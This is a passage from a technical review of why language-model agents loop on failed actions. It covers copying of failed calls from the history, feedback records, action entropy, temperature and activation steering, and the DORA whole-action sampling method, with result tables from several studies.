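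Reducing repetition and measuring the effect on success would provide stronger evidence. The warning in BabyAI-Text did this to a limited extent. As repeats fell, the share of missions Jev completed rose from 21% to 26%, but the difference could be due to chance. The instructions also explained what each action does, so even a real improvement might not have come from fewer loops.

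## How a repeated action becomes more probable

A harness records a failed action so that the model can avoid repeating it. But the record also adds the action's words to the history, and language models tend to copy recent text in their context. If this tendency has a stronger effect than the error message, each failed attempt makes the model more likely to try the same action again.

### Repeated sentences

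Researchers first studied this tendency in ordinary text, without actions or feedback. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles and let it continue passages with greedy decoding. The model often repeated the same sentence over and over, although people almost never write a sentence twice in a row.

Xu and colleagues repeated a sentence by hand and tracked the probability of its words. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". A single earlier occurrence raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens. Further repetitions almost always raised it further, until it levelled off. They call this effect self-reinforcement. It was stronger for sentences that already had a high probability under the model, which are the sentences that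 greedy decoding tends to produce.

*Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found the same effect in much larger models, up to the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA. In the 7B version, repeating "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. Even strings of random words became likely after enough repetitions.

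Repetition can make a token more probable even when only part of the text repeats. Yan and colleagues kept two tokens of a sentence and replaced the rest with new random tokens each time. Within several repetitions, the probability of the second token following the first rose from about 0 to 0.4 when the two were adjacent, and to about 0.2 when they were further apart. An agent that opens one drawer after another may therefore become more likely to open another, even though it never repeats a command word for word.

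Yan and colleagues trace the effect to the training text. In Wikipedia, the more often a word has appeared in a passage, the more likely it is to appear again, so a model that predicts text well has to learn this pattern. The effect grew with model size. It also helps a model pick up an answer format from a few examples.

Models can also fall into repetition by means other than copying. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters the first 50 characters of 16,000 human-written sentences. With greedy decoding, 82% of the continuations fell into repetition. Mahaut and Franzon then wrote out the same repeating sequences twice and had the models continue them. The output was identical, but the models gave the repeating words a high probability from the start after a natural opening, whereas after the written-out sequences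 the probability was lower at first and rose as the repetitions accumulated.

The models also used partly different attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier text to the current position, when copying a written-out sequence than when repeating themselves after a natural opening. A few heads worked against the repetition in the first case, and almost none did in the second. An agent could likewise repeat an action either because the history contains it or because the task itself keeps leading the model to it.

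### What a failure record does

An agent's history differs from repeated prose in one important way, because it also reports that the action failed. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured whether that report is enough to counter copying. Let C be the history before an attempt, a the action that fails, and o the resulting error message. The corrective gain is

G = log p(a | C) − log p(a | C, a, o),

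where p is the probability that the model writes the whole action, token for token. If the record works as intended, the failed action becomes less likely and G is positive. A negative G means that the record has made the model more likely to repeat the action.

To separate copying from the meaning of the message, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral message n, which acknowledges the call without reporting success or failure. This gives two terms:

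copying term = log p(a | C, a, n) − log p(a | C)

meaning term = log p(a | C, a, o) − log p(a | C, a, n)

The first measures the effect of having the action in the history, and the second measures the added effect of the report of failure. Their sum is −G. Gumaan also tried a false message reporting that the call had succeeded.

The main tests used six small models and a simulated office called ToolShed, with twelve tools for tasks such as finding a contact or scheduling a meeting. Gumaan introduced fixed kinds of error into correct calls, such as misnaming an argument or writing a date in words, so every model faced the same kinds of error regardless of the mistakes it would have made itself. In a second environment, CodeRepair, the action was a short Python function with one deliberate fault, and the message was the Python interpreter's real output. Gumaan tested only the three smallest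 models in this environment.

The table shows the results for ToolShed. The first three numeric columns are in nats. The repeat probability is the failed call's share of the total probability of four candidates: the failed call, the correct call and two other wrong calls. The last column is the share of cases in which greedy decoding would repeat the failed call exactly.

| Model | Corrective gain | Copying term | Meaning term | Repeat probability before | After | Exact repeats after |
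|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −23.9 | 21.7 | 2.2 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | −18.6 | 16.1 | 2.5 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −13.9 | 9.9 | 4.0 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −21.5 | 18.3 | 2.8 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −12.4 | 9.4 | 3.3 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −13.9 | 11.7 | 2.2 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 27% |
| Average | −17.4 | 14.5 | 2.8 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 19% |

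The gain was negative for every model, and on at least 90% of each model's calls. On average, the repeat probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54. The copying term accounts for 83% of the total effect (14.5 of 17.4 nats). Greedy decoding never produced the failed call before the attempt but did so in 19% of cases afterwards, nearly all of them from the SmolLM2 family.

The correct call's log-probability also rose, by 4.3 nats, because it shares most of its tokens with the failed call. Copying raised the failed call's log-probability by about 13 nats more than that.

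### From one nat per token to a likely action

Divided by the length of the action, the average rise in ToolShed is 1.03 nats per token, and CodeRepair gave nearly the same figure. One token's probability therefore rises by a factor of e^1.03, or about 2.8. For an action of ten tokens, the factors multiply:

e^(10 × 1.03) = e^10.3 ≈ 30,000.

The probability of an action that had one chance in a million is now about 3%, and that of an action that had one chance in 100,000 is about 30%. The increase depends heavily on the action's length, since the same rise per token makes a three-token action only about 22 times as likely.

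Because a probability can't rise above 1, however, an action that a model would already write 30% of the time can gain at most ln(1/0.3) = 1.2 nats. An average rise of 17.4 nats is possible only because most of the broken calls were extremely unlikely before Gumaan put them into the history. The largest rises, between 30 and 52 nats, came from calls that tried to write to a protected system file, which nothing in the task suggested. Mistakes a model might plausibly make, such as giving text where the tool expects a list, gained between 1 and 19 nats.

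The averages therefore show how strongly these models copy, but they overstate how much a failure record changes the probability of a mistake the model chose itself.

### Changing the record

If copying is the main cause, rewording the error message should matter little and removing the failed call should matter a lot. Gumaan tested this on two of the models. The table shows how much each change raised or lowered the log-probability of repeating the failed call, compared with the standard record.

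| Change to the record | SmolLM2-135M | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter error message | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Longer message with a hint at the correction | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Message also quotes the failed call | +1.3 | +0.1 |
| Instruction not to repeat failed calls | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| Failure placed earlier in the history | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| The same call fails twice | +3.1 | +3.6 |
| The same call fails three times | +3.3 | +4.8 |
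| A different wrong call fails instead | −15.7 | −11.7 |
| Description replaces the failed call | −21.7 | −11.1 |
| Only a note that an attempt failed | −24.2 | −13.0 |

Rewording the message made no measurable difference. A second failure of the same call raised the call's log-probability by more than 3 nats, which is self-reinforcement despite two reports of failure. The third failure raised it much less, perhaps because the call was already close to its maximum probability.

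Removing the text of the failed call produced by far the largest reductions. In the description condition, the harness keeps the tool's name and the type of error but leaves out the call. A bare note that an attempt had failed did at least as well, so the benefit did not depend on how Gumaan worded the descriptions. Across all six models, descriptions removed 76% of the rise in the failed call's log-probability, which still remained about 4 nats higher than before the attempt.

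### When the agent makes its own mistakes

Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B act freely on 24 office tasks, with greedy decoding and at most six steps per task. The test compared four remedies: telling the model not to repeat failed calls, deleting the failure from the history, replacing the call with a description, and banning the failed string.

The decoder enforces the ban by setting the probability of a banned string's last token to zero once the model has written all the tokens before it. Blocking the first token would also block the corrected call, which usually begins the same way.

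| What the agent gets after a failure | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeat an earlier one | Runs ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call and error message | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Call, message and instruction | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Nothing (failure deleted) | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Description | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Call and message, with ban | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Description, with ban | 33% | 7% | 4% |

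Here a run ends in a loop if the agent uses up its six steps and has repeated an action along the way.

Deleting the failure from the history produced the most repetition, because it restores the history that led to the mistake, and with greedy decoding the same history always leads to the same action. A repetition rate of 80% is close to the maximum in a run this short, since the first of five identical failed calls doesn't count as a repeat.

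Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, nevertheless recommends clearing the history before a retry. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents repair real software, agents would have solved 98.6% of tasks within three tries if their attempts had been independent, but they solved only 81.2%. Yang explains the gap with a model in which each step is 7.1 times as likely to go wrong if the history contains a failed attempt. A gap like this can also arise if some tasks are much harder than others, because an agent that fails a hard task once will probably fail it again. Yang's recommendation conflicts with Gumaan's less than it seems to, because Gumaan tested only greedy decoding, whereas a clean restart can produce a different action if the decoder samples at random.

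The comparison with deletion also weakens Gumaan's claim that feedback backfires. Repeats made up 31% of failed calls with the standard record and 80% with no record. When the model had made the mistake itself, seeing the failure usually led it to write something else. The record made repetition more likely only for the artificial mistakes, most of which the model would hardly ever have made on its own.

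The ban reduced repetition most clearly, but it did not make the agent reconsider. In one task, the agent tried five times to save a number to a file with the same call, which the tool could not parse. Under the ban, it kept the call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. When a description replaced the call, the agent still wrote the identical call five times, so it must have worked it out from the task each time. This is the second cause of repetition that Mahaut and Franzon's results suggest, and removing the text of the call cannot prevent it.

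The case against the instruction is weaker than Gumaan presents it. On matched tasks, the instruction lowered the repeat rate by an estimated 17 percentage points and the description lowered it by 14, but both margins of error include zero. The instruction also raised the number of tasks solved from 10 to 14 out of 24, though Gumaan leaves the reason open. No other remedy raised that number, partly because this small model often wrote a sentence about what it had done instead of calling a tool.

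### Narrowing before the first repetition

In longer tasks, an agent may narrow its choices well before it repeats itself. In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Duan, Shieh and colleagues studied agents that type commands into a computer's command line. In runs that ended in a loop, action entropy gradually fell below its level in normal runs, starting tens to hundreds of turns before the loop. To warn of loops, they statistically compared the entropy of an agent's recent turns with that of runs without loops.

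If the entropy falls before the first repetition, exact copying cannot have started the decline. Yan and colleagues' findings on partial matches suggest that similar commands might have started it. The agent might also have settled on one approach and stopped producing alternatives. However, Duan and colleagues calculate entropy from single-token probabilities, so some of the decline may concern only the wording of commands.

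They also tested two ways to intervene. One raises the temperature when needed, and the other replaces the history with a summary.

| Share of runs with a loop | No intervention | Adaptive temperature | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

Summaries should remove most of the repeated text from the history, but most of the loops remained. Copying therefore probably doesn't fully explain these agents' loops, although a summary can still preserve the idea that the agent was stuck on.

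*TIDE* (2026), which compares agents in puzzles, household tasks and online shopping, also found lower action entropy during loops than at other steps, and attributes most loops to overconfidence. But it counts a step as part of a loop only if the agent has just completed the same cycle of actions, and repetition by itself lowers entropy. The timing in Duan and colleagues' runs is better evidence that the narrowing comes before the loop.

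### Noisier feedback and fewer loops

If an unchanged history keeps producing the same action, random errors in the feedback might help an agent stop repeating it. Zenkri and Brock found signs of this in *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), using a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four movable parts that can block one another. At each step, the agent chooses a part and a robot arm tries to move it. The agent has 20 steps to work out which moves will free the target part.

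OpenAI's o1 solved the physical puzzle in 80% of its runs, whether it received colour images, images with depth information or an exact text description. It reached that rate in 11 steps with colour images and 15 with the text description, although it misjudged the result of its action more often with colour images (22% of steps against 5%). With only ten runs per condition, the difference in speed could easily be due to chance.

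Zenkri and Brock therefore ran a larger experiment in simulation, using GPT-4o. They reversed the reported outcome of each action with a set probability, which they varied from 0% to 60%, and did 30 runs at each level. The success rate rose from 23% with accurate reports to about two thirds when 40% of reports were false, then fell. A rise that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

If 50% of the reports were false, they would carry no information, so GPT-4o did best when it could learn very little from them. It must have been using accurate reports badly. Zenkri and Brock point to loops, which they define as any sequence of at least three actions that occurs twice or more in a run. About 80% of runs contained a loop when the reports were accurate, and the rate was roughly a quarter lower when 40% of reports were false. In their explanation, a failed move leaves the puzzle unchanged, so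 the agent keeps reading the same description and has no new reason to try something else, whereas a false report changes what the agent reads.

The decline in loops is small compared with the near-tripling of success, so it probably accounts for only part of the improvement. Some of the decline may also result from the improvement, since successful runs are shorter, as in LLM-WikiRace. A comparison with an agent that moves parts at random would help show how much of the benefit came from random variation alone.

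### Does the model misread the feedback?

A simpler explanation for repetition is that the model does not understand that its action failed. Gumaan rejects this because the copying term is much larger than the meaning term. But the meaning term would also be about zero if the model ignored the error message completely. It should be large and negative if the model understood the message and acted on it, and could then cancel out the copying. In ToolShed, the meaning term was slightly positive for all six models.

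The results with false success messages support the same conclusion. Only the smallest model was less likely to repeat a call after a report of failure than after a report of success, and the difference was half a nat. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the report of failure made repetition 2.9 nats more likely. The comparison is imperfect, since an agent has little reason to repeat a successful call either. Still, the results suggest that these models copy the failed call and make poor use of the message. In CodeRepair, the interpreter's output only slightly lowered the probability of repeating the faulty program.

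Misreading past events is a less convincing explanation for loops in more capable models. The game-playing model Jev could nearly always tell whether it had already visited a place, yet it looped anyway. In the lockbox simulation, false reports were associated with fewer loops, but they should be associated with more if such misreading caused the loops.

*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested the question more directly by giving reasoning models a problem with a wrong solution and asking them to check that solution before writing their own. Accuracy fell, and it still fell substantially on most tasks when the prompt stated that the earlier solution was wrong.

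One of the tasks was the Game of 24, in which the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. After seeing a wrong solution, the models gave answers that were closer to it in structure than the answers they gave without seeing it. This was generally true even when a model had correctly judged the solution to be wrong. In those cases, accuracy partly recovered for Nvidia's Nemotron models but remained far below its normal level for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

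### Evidence from larger models

Gumaan's models had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind most current agents. In the SmolLM2 family, the effect shrank from −23.9 to −13.9 nats as model size increased, because the larger models copied less. A line fitted through all six models would reach zero at about 38 billion parameters. Leaving out one model at a time moves that point to between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan does not treat it as a prediction.

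Other evidence on model size is mixed. Frequency bias in Gemma 2 also fell sharply between 2 and 27 billion parameters, but Yan and colleagues found stronger self-reinforcement in larger models. However, their models were continuing plain text, without instructions or reports of failure.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested models with more than 200 billion parameters on a simple task. On each turn, the model was given a word and had to look up its number in a list and add it to a running total. They altered the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. They scored only the latest addition, so an old error did not automatically make the new answer wrong.

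Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were almost perfect when the history contained no errors, but became less accurate as the share of errors rose. This is evidence that past mistakes can make new ones more likely even in very large models, although the new mistakes did not necessarily repeat the old ones. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models kept their accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this may come from training that rewards correct answers, or from removing earlier reasoning from the history.

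In Cheng and colleagues' results, reasoning does not always give this protection. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of competition mathematics problems, chosen because open models solved them only some of the time.

| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% |
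| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% |

The two strongest models lost only two or three percentage points, and nothing on some of the sets. The test may understate their difficulty with their own mistakes, because the wrong solutions came from weaker models and may have been easier to dismiss. The open models' results probably differ from those on Sinha and colleagues' running-total task because here the wrong solution addressed the same problem the model had to solve. In the running-total task, each turn brought a new word, and the reasoning models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

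According to the review of earlier work in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), newer models have overcome self-reinforcing loops in many cases, but reasoning models can still loop. Some avoid a correct but difficult step and keep returning to easier ones, while others repeat themselves within their own reasoning. In such cases, the repetition can begin in the model's reasoning before the harness has recorded any failed action.

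## Why a higher temperature does not reliably produce exploration

Raising the temperature is the simplest way to make an agent's output more random, but it may not stop the agent from repeating the same action. Temperature acts on single tokens, and an agent explores only if its actions change.

### Varied tokens and varied actions

Suppose a model must end its reply with the name of one of two arms. Each name is a single token, and their logits differ by 5. At temperature τ, the decoder draws the weaker arm with probability

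1 / (1 + e^(5/τ)),

which is 0.7% at temperature 1 and 7.6% at temperature 2. Over 100 rounds with an unchanged gap, the agent would try the weaker arm less than once on average at temperature 1 and seven or eight times at temperature 2. That would be a useful amount of exploration if the arm's name were the only token affected.

The decoder applies the same temperature to every token in the reply. If each token has a 1% chance of breaking the required format, a 50-token reply is valid with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%. Because the vocabulary is large, the chance of a bad token can also rise much faster than the chance of choosing the weaker arm. Suppose only one token fits the format at some position, and 100,000 others each have a logit 20 lower. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 then increases the chance of a bad token at that position from about 0.02% to about 82%.

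| | Temperature 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder draws the weaker arm | 0.7% | 3.4% | 7.6% |
| Decoder draws a format-breaking token | 0.02% | 14% | 82% |

Real logits are less regular than this, but the example shows how replies can become incoherent over a narrow range of temperatures, before the temperature is high enough for the model to choose the weaker arm reasonably often.

Top-p sampling removes most of the unlikely tokens, but it can also remove the weaker arm. At temperature 2, the stronger arm has a probability of 92.4%, so with p = 0.9 the decoder keeps only that arm. Wang and colleagues set p to 0.5 in half of the decoding tests on their two-planet bandit. At that setting, a choice between two names is almost deterministic at any temperature.

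When the model writes a thought before its answer, most of the randomness goes into the thought. In the fishing example, it might write "North has paid on both casts, so I'll go back there", "The best record so far belongs to north" or "I know little about the other spots, but north looks safe". All three end in a cast at north. Since the reply determines the action, the entropy of replies splits into two parts:

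H(reply) = H(action) + H(reply, given the action).

A higher temperature can vary the wording of a model's replies without changing its action. If the model chooses among 1,000 equally likely wordings that all end in "north", the entropy of its replies is ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats, but the entropy of its actions is 0. A higher temperature helps exploration only if some of the reasoning it makes more likely leads to a different action.

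Changing a single token can also change the action completely. "Open the wooden door" and "open the wooden box" differ by one word but may lead to different parts of a game.

### Commitment to one of two equal buttons

In *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024) tested whether temperature affects commitment in a bandit. They gave the open model Mixtral-8x7B two buttons with normally distributed rewards. The standard deviation was 10, and the means were 95 and 105, 99 and 101, or both 100. The prompt followed ReAct, a format in which the model writes a short thought before each action. In every round, they generated 25 replies, discarded those without a valid action and carried out one of the remaining actions at random. They also used the 25 replies to estimate the action entropy.

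In 65 runs per setting, Mixtral tended to settle on one button after a few rounds, and its action entropy fell quickly in all three settings. When the buttons' means were 99 and 101, an agent would have needed about 200 trials of each button before the difference between the means reached twice its standard error. Mixtral committed long before that, often to the wrong button, and it also committed when the means were equal.

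Rahn and colleagues then raised the temperature in the equal-means setting until Mixtral could no longer complete a run with valid actions. Up to that point, its tendency to commit to one arm hardly changed. The design may hide some of the temperature's effect, because replies that are still valid at a high temperature are more likely to be those where the decoder happened to draw probable tokens.

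They also tested how Mixtral's thoughts affected its actions. After each token of a recorded reply, they had Mixtral complete the rest 20 times and counted how often it chose the first button. In round 4 of one run, that frequency shifted as the thought progressed, so the wording influenced the choice. In round 17, it stayed nearly constant throughout, so Mixtral's choice no longer depended on what it wrote, and varying the thought could not change the action. This is a single example, but it fits the rapid fall in action entropy across the runs.

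### Steering the activations

Rahn and colleagues next tried to change the choice inside the network. As a model reads text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Adding a fixed list, or vector, to the activations at one layer can shift the model's behaviour in a consistent direction. To find a direction that increases exploration, they recorded Mixtral's activations just before each reply and weighted them by the action entropy at that moment:

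u = (1/Z) Σₖ Σₜ hₖₜ (zₖₜ − z̄ₖ).

Here zₖₜ is the activation vector in round t of run k, z̄ₖ is the average for that run, hₖₜ is the action entropy and Z is the sum of all the entropies. Within a run, the differences from the average sum to zero, so a run with constant entropy would contribute nothing to u. The vector u therefore points towards what the activations have in common when action entropy is higher than usual for that run. During new runs, Rahn and colleagues added 2u to the activations at layer 16, near the middle of the network, for every token the model generated.

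On 100 recorded prompts, action entropy rose clearly as the multiple of u increased, while changing the temperature had almost no effect. In full runs, the steered model was much less likely to commit early. On one prompt, the unsteered model wrote that its confidence in button 2 was confirmed and pressed it again, while the steered model noted that both buttons were variable and went back to button 1. Words such as "reinforces" and "superior" stood out in the unsteered model's thoughts, and "variance" and "uncertainty" in the steered model's.

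A vector with the same numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the effect depends on the vector's direction and not just on disturbing the model. A vector computed from the button task also worked when the prompt described slot machines. The method gave similar results with DBRX, another open model.

Rahn and colleagues conclude that these models explicitly represent uncertainty about their actions. But action entropy falls during a run, so the high-entropy moments come mostly from early rounds, and the vector may partly make the model act as if its history were still short. Their main results also concern entropy and patterns of choice, not reward. The results show that steering makes a model switch more often, but not that the model switches when it has reason to.

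### When temperature does vary the choice

Raising the temperature can widen a model's choices if the model has not already settled on one. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026) had Qwen3-8B play tic-tac-toe and three variants with larger boards or different winning patterns. They compared the entropy of the original model's play with that of a version fine-tuned on a single best move per position, both with reasoning mode off.

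| Change in temperature | Gain in entropy, original model | Gain, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 to 1.3 | 0.48 | 0.06 |

The original model spread its probability over several moves, and a higher temperature spread it further. After fine-tuning, one move was so much more probable than the others that the same temperature increases had little effect. The prompts showed only the current board, so the model had no earlier moves to copy. An agent that has filled its history with one action probably resembles the fine-tuned model more than the original.

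Turning on reasoning mode lowered action entropy in 21 of 24 comparisons, and in the other three the model was nearly deterministic with or without it. Accuracy improved substantially only in ordinary tic-tac-toe, so better play doesn't explain most of the drop in entropy. Sha and colleagues suggest that reasoning amplifies the model's slight initial bias toward one move.

Temperature also made little difference to most of the newer models in Karim and Keon's protein search when they repeated part of the experiment at temperature 1 instead of 0. On the artificial candidates, the share of measurements that were repeats fell by 0.3 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7, 1.0 for DeepSeek V3.1 and 5.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose share was still 90%. The final picks hardly changed. In the same task, the list of ten untried candidates had reduced repeats by 18 to 31 percentage points.

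A higher temperature does not guarantee more varied ideas in open conversation either. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) found no consistent relation between temperature and how much the meaning varied in simulated conversations between models. For two of the models, separate runs differed more at temperature 0 than at some higher settings, because the runs still had different starting points and histories. At temperature 2, the wording varied more but the conversations became less coherent.

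### Sampling whole actions

If randomness among tokens reaches the actions so unreliably, an agent could draw at random from complete actions instead. This is the approach of Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *DORA Explorer*. DORA, short for Diversity-Oriented Ranking of Actions, is a program around an unmodified model. In text games, it works as follows at each step:

1. The model decides whether to act greedily or explore. The prompt tells it to explore only if it is stuck in a loop or unsure what to do next.
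2. If it acts greedily, it writes one action at temperature 0 and the step ends.
3. If it explores, it chooses a number λ that sets how strongly the draw will favour the best-scoring actions.
4. It lists 20 possible actions in a single reply. Gurjar and colleagues ask for a list because separate requests tend to return the same likely action again and again.
5. The program removes any action that the agent has already used at the same observation, meaning the same text from the game.
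6. The program scores the remaining actions and draws one at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores and λ.

The score of an action a comes from the log-probabilities of its tokens. The program takes their mean and their variance and rescales each so that the candidates run from 0 to 1:

s(a) = 0.8 × rescaled mean − 0.2 × rescaled variance.

The mean favours actions that the model considers likely. The variance term penalises actions in which some tokens are much less likely than others. Gurjar and colleagues found that such actions were often malformed. The probability of drawing an action is proportional to e^(λs), where s is the action's score. At λ = 0 all candidates are equally likely to be drawn, and at high λ the best-scoring one is almost always drawn.

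In the locked pantry from the earlier example, the agent has already tried "go north", so the program removes it. Suppose three candidates remain:

| Action | Mean log-probability | Variance | Score | Chance at λ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look in jar | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 58% |
| Take jar | −1.0 | 0.4 | 0.62 | 37% |
| Sing | −3.0 | 2.2 | −0.20 | 5% |

This procedure differs from raising the temperature in two ways. The decoder samples from complete commands, so making an unlikely action more probable doesn't introduce stray tokens. The rescaling also discards the size of the model's preference. With only two one-token candidates, the better one scores 0.8 and the other 0, whether their logits differ by 5 or by 50. At λ = 2.5, the program picks the weaker one 12% of the time either way. Temperature 2 would pick it 7.6% of the time with a gap of 5 and almost never with a gap of 50. DORA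 can therefore break a high-confidence loop that a higher temperature cannot, but only if the model decides to explore.

### DORA in the bandit

For the bandit, Gurjar and colleagues replaced the model's choice of λ with a fixed schedule that rises from 0 to 40, slowly at first. DORA therefore chooses arms almost at random at first, and by the end it takes the arm the model ranks highest nearly every time. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on the hard five-arm problem for 500 rounds, with a summarised history and no written reasoning. Each language-model result comes from 20 runs, and each reference-strategy result comes from 1,000.

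| Agent | Suffix failures | Rounds on best arm | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 1% | 82% | 17.6 |
| Thompson sampling | 0% | 74% | 25.7 |
| Greedy strategy | 47% | 52% | 48.5 |
| Epsilon-greedy, shrinking ε | 23% | 55% | 45.0 |
| Llama, temperature 0 | 90% | 10% | 90.0 |
| Llama, temperature 0.7 | 90% | 10% | 90.0 |
| Llama, temperature 1 | 85% | 13% | 86.9 |
| Llama, temperature 1.5 | 0% | 68% | 34.6 |
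| Llama, temperature falling from 2 to 0 | 0% | 70% | 37.2 |
| Llama with DORA | 0% | 70% | 28.7 |

Up to temperature 1, Llama did worse than an agent that picks arms at random, which would have an expected regret of 80. The results at temperatures 0 and 0.7 are consistent with two of the 20 runs choosing the best arm in every round and the other 18 never choosing it. At 0.7, the randomness was evidently too weak to make the model switch from its first arm.

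A temperature of 1.5, however, removed every suffix failure and cut regret by more than 60%, to well below that of the greedy strategy. Gurjar and colleagues write that temperatures above 1 prevent consistent exploitation, but at 1.5 Llama chose the best arm almost as often as it did with DORA. With only 20 runs each, the remaining difference in regret between the two could be due to chance.

The likely reason is that doing well on a bandit takes only occasional departures from the favourite arm. Once random draws have landed on the best arm a few times, the summary shows its higher average and the model can start choosing it. This takes time when such draws are rare. In a 200-round version, a quarter of the runs at temperature 1.5 still had a suffix failure, and regret was 28.5, not far below the 32 expected from random choice, compared with 15.3 for DORA. If the 500-round runs started out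 like the shorter ones, they built up about four fifths of their total regret in the first 200 rounds and chose well after that.

The replies in Gurjar and colleagues' experiment were also short. Each was one fixed sentence with the name of a colour. Rahn and colleagues had Mixtral write a thought first, so a high temperature could introduce errors in many more tokens. This difference may explain why a higher temperature helped in Gurjar and colleagues' bandit but not in Rahn and colleagues', although the models and the format of the history also differed.

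The benefit did not always appear, even with short replies. With Qwen2.5-7B over 200 rounds, lowering the temperature during the run gave a suffix failure rate of 90% and a regret of 36.0, while DORA had no suffix failures and a regret of 14.7. On a nine-arm problem, DORA reduced Llama's regret from 131 at temperature 0 to 46, about the same as the greedy strategy's 47.

### The same temperatures in TextWorld

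In the cooking games of TextWorld, Gurjar and colleagues found no temperature that clearly helped. The table gives scores out of 100.

| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral Small 22B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.4 | 27.7 | 60.2 |
| 0.3 | 34.1 | 23.7 | 54.6 |
| 0.7 | 30.7 | 26.7 | 39.8 |
| 1 | 14.3 | 17.7 | 5.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.0 | 21.8 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 0.0 |
| Falling from 2 to 0 | 0.0 | 10.3 | 0.0 |
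| DORA | 44.7 | 44.6 | 73.6 |

At temperature 1.5, which had kept Llama from failing in the bandit, Llama scored no points here and Mistral scored almost none. Qwen lost only about six points. Gurjar and colleagues attribute the decline to invalid or incoherent commands.

The structure of the two tasks adds to the difference. In the bandit, a bad random choice lowers expected reward by 0.2 and doesn't affect the next round. A cooking game requires a sequence of about 14 correct commands, and a wrong one can use up time, move the agent to another room or spoil an ingredient. The agent also has to write each command without a list of legal ones. In such a game, randomness helps only at the steps where the agent doesn't know what to do.

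### Where DORA helped and where it did not

Gurjar and colleagues ran DORA on all five environments in TALES, with three runs per game, and compared it with several prompts. ReAct is the most useful comparison because it was the strongest alternative in several of the harder games. Each cell shows the ReAct score first, then the DORA score.

| Environment | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral Small 22B | Llama 3.1 70B |
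|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld | 31.4 / 45.4 | 22.9 / 50.2 | 57.8 / 74.3 | 57.0 / 71.1 |
| TextWorldExpress | 39.5 / 51.2 | 60.4 / 52.9 | 23.5 / 43.1 | 70.6 / 85.3 |
| ALFWorld | 2.8 / 2.8 | 0.0 / 2.8 | 0.0 / 2.8 | 16.7 / 16.7 |
| ScienceWorld | 9.9 / 19.0 | 15.9 / 16.9 | 26.7 / 32.4 | 44.8 / 63.4 |
| Jericho | 1.9 / 1.4 | 2.9 / 2.2 | 3.4 / 2.9 | 4.7 / 5.2 |

DORA had the highest average score of any method in TextWorld and ScienceWorld with all four models. It scored below ReAct in TextWorldExpress with the smaller Llama, and in Jericho with the three smaller models. In Jericho with the 70B model, it scored above ReAct but slightly below a plain prompt that encouraged exploration (5.2 against 5.6).

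Some of DORA's gains are also less certain than they look from the averages. In TextWorld, Llama 3.1 8B with DORA scored 50.2 here, 44.7 in the temperature comparison and 41.9 in another test, compared with about 40 using the ordinary prompt without DORA. The gains for Qwen and Mistral were larger and more stable.

None of these models is close to the current state of the art, and the best models already finish every TextWorld game in TALES. DORA also needs the log-probabilities of an action's tokens, which most commercial models don't provide, so its effect on the strongest agents is unknown.

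### Fewer loops

Gurjar and colleagues counted a loop whenever the agent repeated an action at the same observation. They counted an escape if the agent reached a new state within the next three steps. These are the totals for Llama 3.1 8B, where "zero-shot" is the ordinary prompt without any reasoning:

| Method | TextWorld: loops | Escapes | ScienceWorld: loops | Escapes | ALFWorld: loops | Escapes |
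|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 612 | 3 | 2,551 | 9 | 811 | 0 |
| Prompt to explore | 663 | 5 | 2,321 | 10 | 721 | 1 |
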